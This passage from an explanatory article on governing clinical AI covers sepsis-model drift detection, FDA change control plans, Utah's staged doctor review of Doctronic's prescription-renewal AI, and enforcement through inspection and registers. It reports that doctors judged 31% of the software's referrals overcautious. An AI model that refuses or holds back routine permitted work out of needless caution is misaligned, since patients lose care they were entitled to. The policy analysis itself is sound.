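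The researchers also tested the drift detector on unaltered data from two hospitals. The detector, which compares 34 measurements with earlier data, raised no false alarms when the patients came from the same hospital. When they came from the other hospital, it gave no warnings for batches of 100 patients, but it did for 11% of batches of 200 and all batches of 500. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year would admit 500 patients in about nine days, while one with 1,500 would take four months.

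Afdideh and colleagues call their work a proof of concept, and their thresholds are illustrative. The detector picks up changes in the patients' data but not in how those data relate to sepsis. If doctors began treating infections earlier, for example, the same temperature and pulse might predict sepsis less well, and the detector would not register the change. Checking unflagged patients could reveal the resulting loss of sensitivity. The researchers did not measure how much staff time the system needs, and they assume that experts have correctly identified the septic patients in new data.

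Other developers use or propose similar rules. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes a team that tests every candidate version of its software against a full set of test cases before release. *ClinGuard* (2026) proposes a registry with a log of changes and a way to restore an earlier version. A hospital that kept such a log could show an inspector which version it used on a given day and why it had accepted that version.

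The FDA lets manufacturers agree on some of these rules with it in advance. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. It then needs no new submission for changes within the plan. The plan binds the manufacturer, but a duty on hospitals could also require the officer to check the new version on local patients.

### Review that shrinks as the software proves itself

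Utah is testing staged review for a different task, renewing prescriptions. The company Doctronic runs an AI system that questions patients and decides whether to renew medicines that a clinician has already prescribed. The system may not renew controlled drugs, start new treatments or change existing ones. The state agreed not to enforce some licensing rules against the company for 12 months.

Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025 despite the word "draft", sets out three stages:

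1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each decision before the prescription reaches the pharmacy.
2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each decision afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review 5% to 10% of renewals every month.

The company must report each month how often doctors agreed with the software. The agreement lists this and other benchmarks for each stage, but its section on case review gives no figure the software must reach. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says that the system must show consistent safety before it moves to the next stage, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot. Without a published pass mark, an outsider can't tell what result would stop the pilot.

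The state wrote that response after the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. The board objected that nobody had consulted it and that patients could remain on unsuitable medicines for months or years. The state refused to suspend the pilot, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, but it also had no robust evidence of benefits.

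TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports the results after five months. The software recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. Doctors agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. They considered 31% of the referrals overcautious.

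At those rates, 1,000 requests would lead to 720 recommended renewals, including about 65 for which a doctor would want more information. In the third stage, a 10% sample would include six or seven of the 65, and the other patients would receive their medicine without that extra check. Most might come to no harm. In the disagreements reported in the first months, the company rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate".

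Agreement with doctors can also make the software look safer than it is. The doctors judged each renewal from information the AI had gathered, so they might have missed a symptom it failed to ask about. They may also have agreed too readily with a recommendation they had already seen. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* reports that doctors agreed with the software as often as with each other, which is encouraging but does not remove either problem. The state later added independent checks of the company's data.

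Checking 250 patients also cannot rule out rare dangers. Even if doctors found no dangerous renewals among them, the true rate could be as high as about one in 80. If they found none among 1,250 patients, it could still be as high as about one in 400.

Utah has changed some details in its newer pilots. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) describes one in which doctors review the first 100 acne prescriptions before they are issued, the next 400 afterwards, and then at least 10% each month. The medical board chose the doctor who oversees these reviews, which makes them more independent of the company. Two other pilots need regulators' written approval before reducing human oversight.

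Staged review would suit the incident-report software well. Safety officers could read all of the first 2,000 reports, which would include about 40 serious ones, and compare their own labels with the software's. If the software performed well enough, they could then read only the reports it labelled serious and a sample of the others. When a new version is introduced, they should go back to reading every report, at least for a while. According to TechTarget, Michelle Mello, a health-law professor at Stanford, warns that companies may make large changes to a tool after hospitals adopt it without facing the same scrutiny again.

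A duty that allows less review as a tool improves suits sepsis alerts less well, because an alert helps the patient only if someone responds to it. A hospital could stop requiring a second check or a written reason as the tool improved, but it could not replace the nurse's response with a review of a monthly sample. The standard for reducing review would also have to count patients who had no alert. If it measured only how often doctors agreed with alerts, a tool could meet it while missing two-thirds of septic patients.

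### Who would enforce the duty?

In England, enforcement could fall to the Care Quality Commission, as the BMJ Innovations study recommends. The commission can already follow up concerns about a provider's wider care. BMJ Group reports that the researchers want to combine the commission's enforcement with central assessment of products. A national body could check a sepsis tool once, leaving each hospital to assess its own threshold, staffing and patients.

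An inspector could ask for a list of the hospital's tools, choose a few, and request the latest local test, the sample of missed cases and the record of any decision to pause a tool. Some hospitals might struggle to produce the list. Thirty-seven organisations claimed exemptions from the researchers' original information request. They most often cited the time and cost of answering it, and commonly said that their data were inaccessible or that they had no central register. Inspectors would also need enough technical knowledge to recognise a poor test.

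A public register would let patients, researchers and other hospitals see which tools a hospital used, but only if it contained the right details. Newsbeast, a Greek news site, reports that researchers studied 1,546 software entries in the European Union's medical-device database and found 386 products with documented AI functions. The database identified the AI in only 28 of them. A useful hospital register would state each tool's purpose, version, alert threshold and latest test results.

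Reports of individual injuries are a poor substitute for inspection or registers. Afdideh and colleagues cite a review of 943 adverse events reported to the FDA for AI devices between 2010 and 2023. The review concluded that the reporting system was insufficient for assessing the devices' safety, partly because a gradual loss of accuracy does not count as a reportable event.

In the United States, the Joint Commission could also make parts of its voluntary AI guidance a condition of accreditation. Many hospitals use accreditation to show that they meet the federal conditions for payment by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people. The federal government could write the duty into those conditions directly. Few hospitals could ignore the threat of losing their Medicare income, but regulators might hesitate to carry it out because the loss could close a small hospital. It would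 be easier to deduct a smaller amount, or to pay extra to hospitals that test their tools.

Payment rules should reward hospitals for testing their tools rather than for getting good results. If a hospital lost money whenever its sepsis tool was found to have low sensitivity, it would have a reason to review fewer unflagged patients so that it found fewer missed cases.
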